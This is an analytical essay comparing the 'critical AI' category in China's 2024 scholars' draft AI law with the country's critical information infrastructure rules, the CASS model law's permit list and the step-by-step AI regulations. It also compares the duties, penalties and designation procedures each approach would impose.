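# China's critical information infrastructure rules as a model for "critical AI" in the 2024 scholars' draft AI law

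## The scholars' draft and China's rules for critical information infrastructure

Critical AI (关键人工智能) is a legal category in an unofficial Chinese draft law on artificial intelligence, which seven scholars and researchers published on 16 March 2024. The draft is an academic proposal with no legal force. It would place extra duties on companies that develop or supply critical AI. Many of those duties closely follow China's existing, binding rules for critical information infrastructure (CII). CII consists of networks and information systems, such as those behind electricity, banking and telecommunications, whose failure or data leakage could gravely harm the country.

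### Who wrote the draft, and what standing it has

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars". Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, led the group that wrote it. Of Zhang's six co-drafters, four teach at other universities of law, politics or economics, and Zhao Jingwu teaches at Beihang University. The sixth, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. The law firm Akin Gump credited the draft to "seven law schools" in *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), which leaves out CAICT.

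Chinese scholars usually offer two or three versions of an important law before it passes, the state-run Global Times reported when the group presented its draft in Beijing. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) produced a rival model law, and neither text has legal effect, according to the Legal 500 lawyers' guide *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The government has published no draft of its own.

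The draft has 96 articles in nine chapters. A long chapter on promoting the industry follows the general principles and covers computing power, training data and open-source software. Later chapters cover users' rights, the duties of developers and providers of AI products and services, supervision, special uses such as medicine and the courts, international cooperation and liability. Critical AI has its own section in the chapter on duties, Articles 50 to 57, and Article 62 adds special state supervision.

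In the law journal article *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), Zhang (2024) argued that China should draw lessons from its earlier internet legislation and borrow from foreign law where reasonable. The critical AI section seems to follow this approach, and the CII rules are the earlier legislation it draws on most visibly.

### The four categories in Article 50

Article 50 defines critical AI by listing four types:

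1. AI "applied to critical information infrastructure".
2. AI with a significant impact on personal rights and interests such as life, freedom and dignity.
3. Foundation models whose compute, parameters and breadth of use are at or above "a certain level".
4. Other cases that laws and administrative regulations prescribe.

Only the first type depends directly on the CII rules. AI applied to a system that already counts as CII becomes critical AI, whatever the AI does. The second type has no precedent in the CII rules, which concern harm to the nation and the public. The draft gives no examples of this type, though software that helps decide on medical treatment would be an obvious candidate.

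The third type is the vaguest. The definitions in Article 94 do not include "foundation model", a large, broadly trained model on which companies can build many different products. No article sets a numerical threshold for compute (the processing power behind a model), parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training) or use. It is also unclear whether a model must pass a threshold on all three measures or just one, which would matter a good deal for a very large model with few users. Zhang described the test differently in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024) ("AI law"), a May 2024 journal forum with fellow drafters and other scholars. She referred to foundation models at a certain level of capability. A regulator who measured capability could end up with a different list of models from one who measured size.

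The fourth type would let the State Council, China's cabinet, add new kinds of critical AI through administrative regulations, without returning to the legislature.

Article 95 would exempt scientific research on AI, personal and family use, and free and open-source AI from the law, and the Central Military Commission would regulate military AI separately. Read literally, the article would exempt a foundation model of any size from Article 50 if its developer gave it away as open source. Han Xuzhi, another of the drafters, defended the open-source exclusion in the forum, arguing that providers of open-source models can hardly control what others do with them and that extra duties would damage an ecosystem on which the industry depends.

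### Where the CII category came from

The Cybersecurity Law, China's basic statute on network security, created the category of critical information infrastructure. The legislature's Standing Committee adopted the law on 7 November 2016 by 154 votes to none with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, and it took effect on 1 June 2017. The original Article 31, in DigiChina's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2018), named sectors such as power, finance and e-government, and any other infrastructure whose destruction, loss of function or data leakage "might seriously endanger" national security, national welfare, people's livelihood or the public interest. It left the exact scope to the State Council, which settled it only in 2021.

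CII protection adds to an older scheme, the multi-level protection system, which covers every network in the country. It ranks networks from 1 to 5 by the damage a successful attack would do. According to a translator's note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an attack at rank 1 harms only particular people and organisations, while one at rank 5 threatens national security to an exceptionally severe degree. The scholars' draft has a similar two-layer design. Its Article 61 would grade all AI by importance and potential harm, and put critical AI under special regulation.

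The upper layer came from abroad. Liu Jinrui, a researcher at the China Law Society, traced its origins in a 2016 paper, *我国网络关键基础设施立法的基本思路和制度建构* ("Basic approach and institutional design for China's legislation on network critical infrastructure"), while the legislature was still debating the cybersecurity bill. The paper begins with an American executive order of July 1996, the first to treat attacks on computers and communications as a threat to infrastructure alongside physical attack. A presidential directive of 1998 defined critical infrastructure as the physical and computer-based systems that the economy and government need in order to function at a minimum level. The Patriot Act of 2001 instead defined a system as critical if its loss would weaken national security, the economy or public health and safety. China's definition is also based on the consequences of loss. According to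 Liu, the Chinese bill borrowed the foreign system and joined it, rather untidily, to the domestic ranks.

China borrowed selectively from foreign law. American rules were largely voluntary for private owners, who could decline government assessments of their weak points, and a 2012 Senate bill that would have imposed binding standards never passed. Liu wanted binding standards for China, but only for a narrow set of private companies. Liu also proposed excluding small businesses, as Germany did, and commercial information technology products, as the American texts did. The definition the State Council later adopted contains neither exclusion. The second exclusion is relevant to AI because a commercial foundation model is the sort of product the American texts left out, whereas Article 50 of the scholars' draft includes it.

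Liu also disliked the name "critical information infrastructure", which suggests telecoms and computing and is an odd label for a nuclear power station. The legislature kept the term.

### How a system becomes CII

The procedure is in the CII Regulations, which the State Council issued in 2021 and which took effect on 1 September of that year. Article 2, in DigiChina's *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021), repeats the sectors from the Cybersecurity Law and adds the defence science and technology industry. It also repeats the test of grave harm. Articles 8 to 11 then set out how officials make a designation, the formal decision that a particular system counts as CII:

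1. The regulator of each important sector becomes its "protection work department". The energy regulator does this job for energy, for example, and the financial regulator for finance.
2. That department writes identification rules to suit its sector and files them with the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry. In writing them it mainly considers three factors: how important a system is to the sector's core business, how much harm would follow if the system broke down or leaked data, and what effect this would have on other sectors.
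3. The department applies its rules, and promptly notifies both the ministry and the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system.
4. If the system later changes so much that the result might be different, the operator must report this. The department then has three months from receiving the report to decide again, and it notifies the operator and the ministry of the outcome.

A control centre that balances supply and demand across a regional power grid would score high on all three factors, because the grid cannot run without it, a failure could black out cities, and the effects would reach hospitals, railways and banks within minutes. The grid operator's recruitment website would score low on each. So the regulator designates particular systems, and a company may run some that are CII and many that are not.

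The operator does not apply for the status, and Articles 8 to 11 give it no way to contest the result. American practice was more lenient here too. Liu notes that owners on the confidential list under a 2013 executive order could ask for a review.

Three sets of authorities oversee the protection of CII. Under Article 3, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, coordinates the work. The Ministry of Public Security guides and supervises protection in every sector, so it receives the identification rules and results. The telecommunications ministry and the other sector regulators protect and supervise CII in their own fields. A large bank may therefore answer to its financial regulator, the police and the internet regulator for the same computer system. Article 27 requires these bodies to coordinate their inspections and avoid duplicate ones.

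The scholars' draft keeps the division by sector. Article 59 would make the relevant State Council departments responsible for AI within their existing remits, with a coordination mechanism above them. The draft has much less detail on designation than the CII Regulations. Article 62 would have "the State" organise the identification of critical AI but does not name a body to do it. Under Article 53, the registration period would start when providers receive notice of the decision. Article 61 would grade AI by its importance to economic and social development and the harm it might cause, but does not connect the grades to the four types in Article 50. The draft omits the third CII factor, the effect on other sectors, which is strange for foundation models because one model may underlie products in dozens of industries. It also has no counterpart to the three-month deadline for a fresh decision,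 although regulators would have to keep the grading standards up to date.

The scholars' draft also differs from the CII Regulations on publicity. Article 62 of the draft would have the state announce which AI it has identified as critical. Under the CII Regulations, the result goes to the operator and the police ministry, with no provision for telling the public. Liu had argued that the results should be secret because a public list of critical systems is a list of targets. An announcement would reveal little about a chatbot with a hundred million users, but announcing that AI inside a power grid is critical under the first type in Article 50 would also reveal that the system around it is CII.

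### The amended Cybersecurity Law

After the scholars wrote their draft, the Standing Committee passed the first amendment to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) presented the new Article 20 as the main news. Under that article, the state supports basic AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power. The state also improves ethical norms and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. The article's second paragraph supports the use of AI to protect networks. It reworks a sentence from the old Article 18, which referred only to "new network technologies".

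Article 20 commits the state to a policy and gives companies no specific duties, but Legal 500 sees it as a statutory basis for later rules on AI. Article 20 does not mention CII, and neither it nor the amended law's CII section contains anything like critical AI, the scholars' central idea.

The nine articles on CII kept their substance but changed their numbers. A new Article 3, on the leadership of the Communist Party, pushed the following articles back by one, and the AI article pushed the later ones back by one more. Anyone who compares the scholars' draft with older commentary on the Cybersecurity Law needs the conversion:

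| Subject | Original law | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Division of work among authorities | Article 8 | Article 9 |
| State policy on AI | none | Article 20 |
| Multi-level protection of all networks | Article 21 | Article 23 |
| Definition of CII | Article 31 | Article 33 |
| Whole section on CII | Articles 31–39 | Articles 33–41 |
| Harmful conduct from abroad | Article 75 | Article 77 |

In CSET's translation of the amended law, Article 36 gives CII operators duties "in addition to" those in Article 21, but this cross-reference is outdated. The amendment moved the old Article 21 duties to Article 23, and Article 21 now concerns public education about cybersecurity.

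The provision on conduct from abroad also changed in substance. The old version covered attacks and other harmful activities against Chinese CII. The new one, as the Library of Congress explains in *China* (2026), covers any activity from abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, and it allows sanctions such as freezing assets if the consequences are grave. The provision therefore no longer depends on whether the target was CII. The first type of critical AI in the scholars' draft still depends on CII status, but the renumbering does not affect it because the draft's Article 50 refers to CII by name rather than by article number.

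## Which infrastructure duties the draft carries over to AI, and which it changes

Articles 51 to 57 of the scholars' draft set out the duties of companies whose AI the authorities have designated as critical, and Article 62 lists the state's tasks. The table compares these duties and tasks with the CII Regulations and the amended Cybersecurity Law.

| Subject | Scholars' draft | CII Regulations | Amended Cybersecurity Law |
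|---|---|---|---|
| Security measures planned, built and used together with the system | 51 | 12 | 35 |
| Priority for secure products | 51 | 19 | none |
| Dedicated security body | 52 | 14 | 36 |
| Yearly risk assessment, in-house or by a third party | 54 | 17 | 40 |
| Emergency plans and incident reports | 56 | 15, 18 | 27, 36 |
| Reporting of mergers and dissolutions | 57 | 21 | none |
| Official spot checks and emergency drills | 62 | 25–27 | 41 |
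| Data-labelling rules | 51 | none | none |
| Registration after designation | 53 | none | none |
| Disclosure of risks to users | 55 | none | 24 (all network products) |
| Means for human supervision | 55 | none | none |
| Leave to interrupt operation | 56 | none | none |
| Public announcement of designations | 62 | none | none |
| Liability unless the provider proves it was not at fault | 85 | none | none |
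| Background checks on key staff | none | 14 | 36 |
| National security review of purchases | none | 19 | 37 |
| Confidentiality agreements with suppliers | none | 20 | 38 |
| Ban on unauthorised penetration testing | none | 31 | none |
| Storage of data inside mainland China | none | none | 39 |

### The duties that carry over

The yearly risk assessment is the closest match. Under Article 17 of the CII Regulations, an operator must test its systems at least once a year, either itself or through a contractor, promptly correct any problems, and report to its protection work department. Article 54 of the draft repeats these duties almost word for word, but the test would cover more. The CII test covers cybersecurity weaknesses. Article 42 of the draft, which describes risk assessments for all AI, also covers bias, effects on the public and on individuals, and whether the company has carried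 out any legally required ethics review. Article 54 does not repeat this list but presumably relies on it. A bank with a critical credit-scoring model would then have to check each year whether the model treats applicants fairly, as well as whether anyone can break into it.

Article 12 of the CII Regulations requires operators to plan, build and start using security measures together with the system. A water company commissioning a new control room, for example, has to include security in the design rather than add it after the room opens. Article 51 of the draft applies the same requirement to critical AI, but *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the draft's special duties begin only after designation. A foundation model may become critical partly because so many people use it, and by then its developer has already planned and built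 it, though the duty could still apply to the next version.

Article 52 of the draft would require a dedicated security body, as Article 14 of the CII Regulations does. The CII Regulations also give this body eight groups of tasks, including staff training and emergency exercises. Operators must fund and staff it, and its members must take part in decisions on cybersecurity. The operator's top management bears overall responsibility. The draft has none of these provisions. It would require the company to name a person responsible for AI protection, publish that person's contact details and report them to the regulator. This requirement seems to come from the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, whose own Article 52 has nearly the same provision for data protection officers.

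The draft's emergency duties are closest to Article 27 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which applies to every network operator. Both require a company to prepare an emergency plan, activate it at once when an incident occurs, take remedial measures and report to the authorities. The CII Regulations require reports only of major incidents and major threats, to both the police and the sector regulator. Article 56 of the draft requires reports of any "AI security incident", but only to the AI regulator. Since Article 43 already requires all developers and providers to report major incidents, critical AI companies would apparently have to report minor ones too. The draft does not define an AI security incident, so it is hard to say how many reports this would produce. If dangerous advice from a chatbot counts, the provider of a popular one might have to report incidents several times a day.

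Article 57, on mergers, divisions and dissolutions, follows Article 21 of the CII Regulations. The company must report the change promptly and then handle the critical AI as the regulator requires. For infrastructure such as a waterworks, the rule makes sense because someone has to keep it running if its owner dissolves. For a model, the regulator might decide who receives the trained parameters or how long customers keep access. The draft doesn't limit what the regulator may require.

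The preference for secure products also carries over, but it would apply to more kinds of parties. The CII rule binds operators when they buy network products and services. Article 51 would bind users of critical AI as well as developers and providers, so a hospital that only subscribes to a critical diagnostic system would have to give priority to "secure and trustworthy" equipment. Under Article 62, the state would publish a procurement catalogue for critical AI, but it is unclear whether this would list products for critical AI companies to buy or critical AI for others to buy.

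The CII rules place the duties on the operator, while the draft places most of them on both the developer and the provider. If a grid company buys a forecasting model from a supplier, the grid company is the operator under the CII Regulations but only a user under the draft. Its supplier, and the developer if that is a different firm, would need a security body, an emergency plan and a yearly assessment. Article 54 does not make clear whether the two firms could share one assessment.

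### Whether the borrowing was deliberate

The drafters do not seem to have said publicly that they modeled their text on the CII rules. The abstract of Zhang's article recommends learning from past internet legislation without naming CII, and the drafters Global Times quoted at the launch compared their text with the EU's AI Act instead. In the May 2024 forum by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, Yang Jianjun repeated the formula about planning, building and using security measures together, but did not say where it came from. Zheng Zhifeng came closer when he wrote that an AI law should review existing digital legislation and restate its useful lessons in terms of AI, but he was referring to laws on data, algorithms and computing power in general.

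The borrowing therefore has to be inferred from the text. A single shared phrase would not be enough evidence, since other Chinese laws can use similar wording. Environmental law, for example, has long required factories to design, build and start up pollution controls together with the plant. The order of the articles is better evidence. Apart from the procurement rule, which has moved, the rules on security measures, the security body, yearly assessment, incident reports and mergers appear in the same order in the CII Regulations (Articles 12, 14, 17, 18 and 21) and the draft (Articles 51, 52, 54, 56 and 57).

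The last two items of Article 62 cover spot checks with proposals for improvement, then regular drills to improve companies' ability to respond to incidents and to cooperate. The first two items of Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law, in the CSET translation, cover the same things in the same order and in almost the same language. Together with the other parallels, this makes it very likely that the drafters worked from the CII texts.

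### The duties left out

The duties the draft omits mostly concern hostile insiders, suppliers and foreign access. CII operators must run security background checks on the head of the security body and on staff in key posts, with help from the police and the state security authorities. They must also sign confidentiality agreements with suppliers and supervise compliance. Purchases that may affect national security must pass a government review. The draft keeps only the general preference for secure products, so a company training a very large foundation model could choose its own chips and engineers without meeting any of these three requirements.

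The draft also omits the ban on unauthorised testing. Article 31 of the CII Regulations prohibits anyone from scanning CII for vulnerabilities or running penetration tests (simulated attacks) that may endanger it without approval from a competent authority or the operator. The law firm CMS, in *PRC Promulgated Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure* (2021), warned that unapproved tests would probably be treated as illegal intrusion. Testers could be fined and detained, then barred from key cybersecurity posts for five years, or for life after a criminal conviction. A similar rule for critical AI could have stopped outside researchers from checking whether a public chatbot will explain how to make a weapon. These researchers would still be subject to the general ban on breaking into networks in Article 29 of the Cybersecurity Law.

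Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law requires CII operators to store personal information and important data from their mainland operations in mainland China. If they need to send such data abroad, they must normally pass a security assessment before doing so. The draft has no equivalent, but the largest AI providers would gain little from this omission because the Personal Information Protection Law imposes a similar storage rule on any company that handles personal information above a volume set by the regulator.

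The draft also omits some smaller duties, including backups for disaster recovery and reports of technical changes that might affect the designation. None of the omissions would loosen the rules for AI inside a power grid or a payment system, because the operator remains subject to the CII rules whatever an AI law provides and would have to pass many of them on to its AI supplier by contract. The omissions matter for the other types of critical AI, above all foundation models.

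### The duties added

Most of the additions have recognisable sources in other rules. Article 51 would require developers of critical AI to write rules for data labelling (tagging the examples a model learns from) and to audit the results. China's interim measures on generative AI have required labelling rules and quality checks since August 2023. The duty in Article 55 to tell users about security risks extends one that Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law already imposes on sellers of network products with security flaws.

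Article 55 would also require "appropriate means of human-computer interaction" so that users can supervise critical AI effectively during use. This is very close to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have suitable human-machine interface tools so that people can oversee them in use. For software that ranks patients for surgery, such tools might include a display of the main reasons for each ranking and a button to override it.

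The permission to interrupt operation is a clearer departure from the infrastructure model. Article 35 of the Cybersecurity Law requires CII to support stable, continuous operation, because the law is meant to prevent harms such as a payment network stopping. Article 56 of the draft would allow developers and providers of critical AI to halt it when necessary, as long as they resume promptly once the risk has gone. None of the critical AI articles requires a company to switch off a dangerous system. The draft also does not specify what happens when the AI is part of CII and the supplier wants to stop it while the operator needs it running.

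Registration under Article 53 probably comes from the Cyberspace Administration's algorithm registry. The registry covers recommendation services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) ("A panorama of China's AI regulations"). It now also covers synthetic media and generative AI. Wang and colleagues report more than 2,500 registrations by August 2024. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider files online within 10 working days of starting the service, and the authority has 30 working days to respond. Article 53 gives the authority the same 30 days but the provider only 7. A company has to work out for itself whether the registry covers its service, whereas a critical AI provider would wait for an official notice. CII operators have no such filing duty, because the regulator that designates them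 already has their details.

Article 85 would shift the burden of proof to the provider when the AI is critical. A provider of ordinary AI would be liable for damage if it had failed to fulfil its duties under the law, while a provider of critical AI would be liable unless it could prove that it was not at fault. Suppose a treatment-planning system recommends a harmful dose. If the system were ordinary, the injured patient would have to show what the provider did wrong, which is hard without access to its records. If it were critical, the provider would have to produce its risk assessments, test results and logs, and would lose if they were missing or poor. Wang and colleagues describe this as a presumption against developers, but the text applies it only to providers.

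The presumption of fault probably also comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, whose Article 69 makes companies liable for harm they cause by handling personal data unless they prove that they were not at fault. An injured person can rely on the presumption only if they know that the system is critical, so the public announcement of designations in the draft's Article 62 has a practical use that it would not have for CII.

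### Fines and a worked example

Article 82 of the draft sets penalties for breaches of any part of the law, so they are the same for critical and ordinary AI. By contrast, under the Cybersecurity Law, a CII operator that refuses to correct a breach faces twice the fine of an ordinary network operator. The 2025 amendment also raised the maximum fine for CII operators from RMB 1 million to RMB 10 million, as Fang Yu noted in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* ("What changes and what stays the same in the Cybersecurity Law").

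| Stage | CII Regulations, Article 39 | Amended Cybersecurity Law, Article 61, for CII operators | Scholars' draft, Article 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach found | Order to correct, warning | Order to correct, warning, possible fine of RMB 50,000–100,000 | Order to correct, warning, loss of illegal income |
| Refusal to correct | RMB 100,000–1 million | RMB 100,000–1 million | Up to RMB 1 million |
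| Serious cases | No higher tier | RMB 500,000–2 million for severe consequences; RMB 2–10 million for exceptionally severe ones | Up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| Highest fine for a responsible individual | RMB 100,000 | RMB 1 million | RMB 1 million |

Under both CII texts, the fine for refusal to correct also applies if the breach has already harmed cybersecurity.

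If the authorities designate a provider's foundation model as critical and the notice arrives on a Monday, the provider has to register by the Wednesday of the following week, assuming no public holiday intervenes. The regulator then has 30 working days, about six weeks, to record the filing or ask for more material. Article 53 would not require the provider to suspend its service in the meantime. The draft sets no deadline for creating the security body or writing the emergency plan.

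If the provider never carried out its yearly assessment, the regulator would first order it to comply, issue a warning and confiscate any illegal income. If the provider refused to comply, it would face a fine of up to RMB 1 million, the same ceiling as in Article 39 of the CII Regulations. If the regulator judged the circumstances serious, the fine could reach 5% of turnover, which for this provider is RMB 200 million. That is 200 times the ceiling in the CII Regulations and 20 times the highest fine in Article 61 of the amended Cybersecurity Law. The regulator could also suspend the business, have its licence revoked and bar the responsible managers from senior posts for a time.

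Article 82 does not specify whether the lower or the higher of its two upper limits applies, so this provider's maximum could be RMB 50 million or RMB 200 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of RMB 1 billion. The article also leaves open whether turnover includes sales outside China.

Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law is almost certainly the model, because it has the same amounts, unclear "or" and list of further penalties. Practice under that law suggests that the higher of the two amounts is the limit. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi RMB 8.026 billion under that law and others, far more than RMB 50 million.

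The upper tiers also have different triggers. In the Cybersecurity Law, they depend on consequences, such as a large data leak or the loss of a system's main functions. Under Article 83 of the draft, regulators would also weigh how long a breach lasted and how much profit it made, so "serious" circumstances could include a long or profitable breach that has not yet hurt anyone. Under Article 93, a company could have its penalty reduced or cancelled if it has an effective compliance system, cooperates, corrects the breach and accepts the penalty.

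The CII rules are harsher than the draft in one case. An operator that uses products without the required security review is fined between one and ten times the purchase price, with no upper limit in yuan. For equipment bought for RMB 50 million, the fine could reach RMB 500 million. The draft leaves out both the review and the fine.

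## Designation, permits or separate rules: the case for each

The drafters never explained why they followed the CII rules, but they said an AI law should put heavier duties on a few systems mainly to spare everyone else from those duties. A rival group at CASS would require permits for listed activities. Other scholars and some officials would deal with specific problems through separate rules and leave a general law for later.

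### Heavier duties for a few

Zhang Linghan gave the fullest argument for critical AI in the May 2024 forum by Yang, Zhang and colleagues. She introduced the category in the part of her essay on promoting the industry, next to the exemptions for research and free open-source AI. She called China a "leading chaser" in AI and quoted Premier Li Qiang's remark that failure to develop is the greatest insecurity. If the heaviest duties fall on a small group, ordinary developers and providers carry a lighter burden.

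Ordinary developers would still have to assess risks and report major incidents under the draft's general duties. The critical AI category reduces their obligations only in comparison with a law that applied the strictest duties to everyone, and nobody in the forum proposed such a law.

Zhang's other reason is that nobody can predict how AI will develop. Regulators should therefore reassess how they grade AI as technology, sectors and uses change. A model that hospitals start to use for triage could move to a higher grade, and one that a better product has replaced could move to a lower one. But regulators could not change the types in Article 50 on their own.

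Yang Jianjun put security first. He wanted an AI law to prevent attacks, interference, sabotage, illegal use and accidents, a list close to the one in the Cybersecurity Law's definition of network security. He also included reliability, transparency, explainability, fairness and privacy, taken from a 2023 Chinese white paper on AI security standards. In his view, the law should address these concerns throughout, and the built-in security required of critical AI would be one way to do so.

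Cheng Ying used foreign examples to argue for regulating some AI more strictly than the rest. Most obligations in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk AI, and among general-purpose models the Act concentrates on those with systemic risk. The American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required disclosures only for models more capable than GPT-4. Cheng wanted Chinese law to set a similar focus, based on use, technical capability and number of users, and to relax control elsewhere. She feared that uniform rules would slow China's effort to catch up and favour large companies that can afford to comply, so she proposed simpler filing and cheaper testing for small ones. She wrote of "high-risk AI" and "foundation models" rather than "critical AI", and her argument would support an EU-style law just as well as the draft she helped to write.

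### Permits for listed activities

Zhou Hui, who leads the CASS group, proposed publishing a "negative list" of AI activities that need a permit. In the first version of the group's model law (DigiChina translation, 2023), a new National AI Office would take the lead in writing the list and update it periodically. The office would consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and what harm would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or illegally obtained it. Article 61 of the scholars' draft has similar criteria for grading AI, so the two groups largely agree on what makes a system important but disagree on what the state should do about it.

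Under the CASS text, a company would need a permit before developing or supplying anything on the list. Only legal entities established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, could apply. They would also have to show that they had qualified staff, quality management, ethics review, emergency plans and enough funding. The authority would have 10 working days for a preliminary check and 45 days, extendable by another 10, for a decision. It could suspend the permit after a major security incident or repeated smaller ones, and revoke it if the company did not fix the problems.

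If the list included large foundation models, a developer might wait about ten weeks before it could start training. It would also have to reapply whenever technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users changed the risk. An update that made the model much better at finding software vulnerabilities would presumably require a new application. Under the scholars' draft, the developer could train, release and update its model without seeking approval.

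The first version required a filing for every AI product and service outside the list. Zhou described a lighter rule in the second version, which he presented at the May 2024 forum. Only providers above a certain number of users, which Zhou did not specify, would have to file, and the authorities would supervise them after release. Companies that only develop AI, or whose services have fewer users, would not have to file.

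Zhou preferred a list because it would be predictable. AI changes quickly, and he thought unclear standards for grading risk would unsettle companies' expectations and raise their compliance costs. A company can read a published list before it invests. Zhou also wanted one main AI regulator, to avoid what Chinese lawyers call "nine dragons governing the water", where several agencies claim authority over the same thing. The scholars' draft would instead keep the existing division of authority among departments.

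The list would make the law predictable only if its entries were precise. Two contributors to Webster and Zhou's *Forum* (2023), a set of comments on the first version, raised this problem. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, wrote that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on the list's exact contents. Mingli Shi warned that a broad or vague list could itself cause uncertainty and hold back technology. For example, an entry for "foundation models with major social influence" would be as unclear to companies as the phrase "a certain level" in Article 50 of the scholars' draft.

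*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the list and the system of permits and registration based on it. Its stated additions include a "safe harbour" that would limit liability for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers, and clauses on users' rights. It also proposes checking whether new and existing laws suit AI as it develops. Its support for small companies includes tax incentives, although the second version already offered tax credits for spending on safety. Most of these changes concern liability and incentives, and the central permit system seems to have survived intact. The listed creators include a Liu Jinrui, apparently the researcher who traced the foreign origins of the CII rules in 2016.

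### Separate rules for concrete problems

Zhang Linghan described a third approach in April 2026, in an article for foreign readers. Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, explained how Chinese regulators had responded to one problem after another:

- Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, after concerns about information bubbles, manipulation of opinion and unfair competition.
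- Rules on synthetic media followed later that year, because realistic fake images, audio and video were making deception easier.
- Interim measures on generative AI came in 2023 and concentrated on services and their content, which left developers more room at the level of the model.
- Measures on labelling AI-generated content followed in 2025.
- In 2026 regulators turned to AI companions and other human-like services, which may make users emotionally dependent.

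Zhang called this approach problem-driven, application-oriented and iterative. She concluded that effective governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on the ability to respond to new risks, experiment with rules and refine them.

This conclusion is awkward for a draft law of 96 articles. Her emphasis on how people use a technology also fits poorly with the third type of critical AI, which depends partly on a model's compute and parameters. But Zhang mentioned neither the draft nor critical AI, and she described China as moving towards a "more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework". She noted that the word "interim" in the generative AI measures leaves room for such a law as the technology matures. Her article describes what Chinese regulators have done, while the draft proposes what the legislature should do next, so she could support the draft without contradicting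 her article.

Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, rejected an all-encompassing law more directly. In an interview published in English as Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao cited the EU's data protection law as a warning. Many countries copied it, but by the time their own laws took effect, the EU had begun to reconsider the original, and the copies were hard to change. AI develops even faster, so a comprehensive statute could be out of date soon after it passed.

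Yao objects to a single large AI law and would rather adjust the existing rules quickly and in small steps. Nearly 800 models have completed the filing that the generative AI measures require, and Yao thinks it is time to discuss whether that procedure needs reform. Yao also thinks the EU's grading of AI by risk is worth trying, so Yao does not object to heavier duties for riskier systems.

Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same CASS law institute as Zhou Hui, wants a general law eventually. In Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) ("Give priority to encouraging innovation and supporting development"), Zhi argued that industries differ too much for one law to regulate them precisely now, and that trying to cover everything could produce a set of empty principles. Court cases and local experiments would meanwhile provide evidence for a later statute. Zhi would wait until lawmakers understand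 how AI develops, how industries use it and how the current rules work, but did not explain how to tell when they do.

Lawmakers are already using this method for cars. In August 2026 the Standing Committee reviewed a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* of 25 August 2026. The scholars' draft also covers autonomous vehicles in its chapter on special uses, and some of those provisions may become unnecessary if the revision passes.

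### Where the positions conflict

The CASS group would control the most sensitive AI before development starts, while the scholars' draft would add its special duties after designation. Among the separate rules, the generative AI measures require filing before deployment, as Yao notes. A new public chatbot may therefore already face an official check before launch, which the draft's articles on critical AI would not require. The draft does not make clear whether the existing filing would continue alongside its own registration.

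A permit makes most sense where a harmful release would be hard to undo, for instance if thousands of people could download a dangerous model within a day. Designation suits systems that become important gradually. A regulator can hardly predict which of fifty similar assistants will end up in every government office, and requiring permits for all fifty would be wasteful.

Predictability also depends on who classifies the system. With a negative list, the company must decide whether its product is on the list, and if it wrongly decides that it isn't, it operates illegally. With designation, officials decide, so the company knows its status once it is notified but may find it hard to budget for the duties beforehand. With separate rules, several may apply to the same product. For example, an AI companion that generates pictures could fall under the rules on generative AI, labelling and human-like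 services. Cheng reported in 2024 that companies already found it hard to separate the official evaluation of large models from ethics review, because the two partly overlapped.

Sun Xiaoxia of Zhejiang University objects to fixed categories altogether in *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China", 2026). Sun distinguishes what a system can do from how well it can reason, explain and correct itself, and argues that danger comes from a mismatch between these abilities and the task. A highly autonomous model that cannot explain itself may do little harm in a game but a great deal in medical diagnosis, while a limited but explainable system might be acceptable in a hospital. Sun would therefore match the rules to a system's stage of development as well as its use. This would avoid some crude labels but make a company's status harder to predict. Sun admits that the law cannot verify machine judgement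 directly and has to infer it from observable behaviour.

Whether China needs a single statute now depends largely on which legal tools it wants. Zhou argued in 2024 that the existing AI rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy, which limits what they cover and how they can regulate it. Chinese ministries cannot create new permits through their own rules, so the negative list would need at least a State Council regulation. The Civil Code lets courts presume fault only where a law provides for it, so the reversed burden of proof in Article 85 of the scholars' draft would need a statute. The State Council might be able to introduce designation and yearly assessments by regulation, as it did for CII, although the CII Regulations had the Cybersecurity Law behind them.

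Someone who thinks registration, labelling and security assessments are enough can therefore wait. But even Zhi wants to move algorithm filing and security assessment into higher-ranking law at a suitable time. Phoebe Zhang (2026) reported in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* that a growing number of cases had also strengthened demands for a comprehensive framework.

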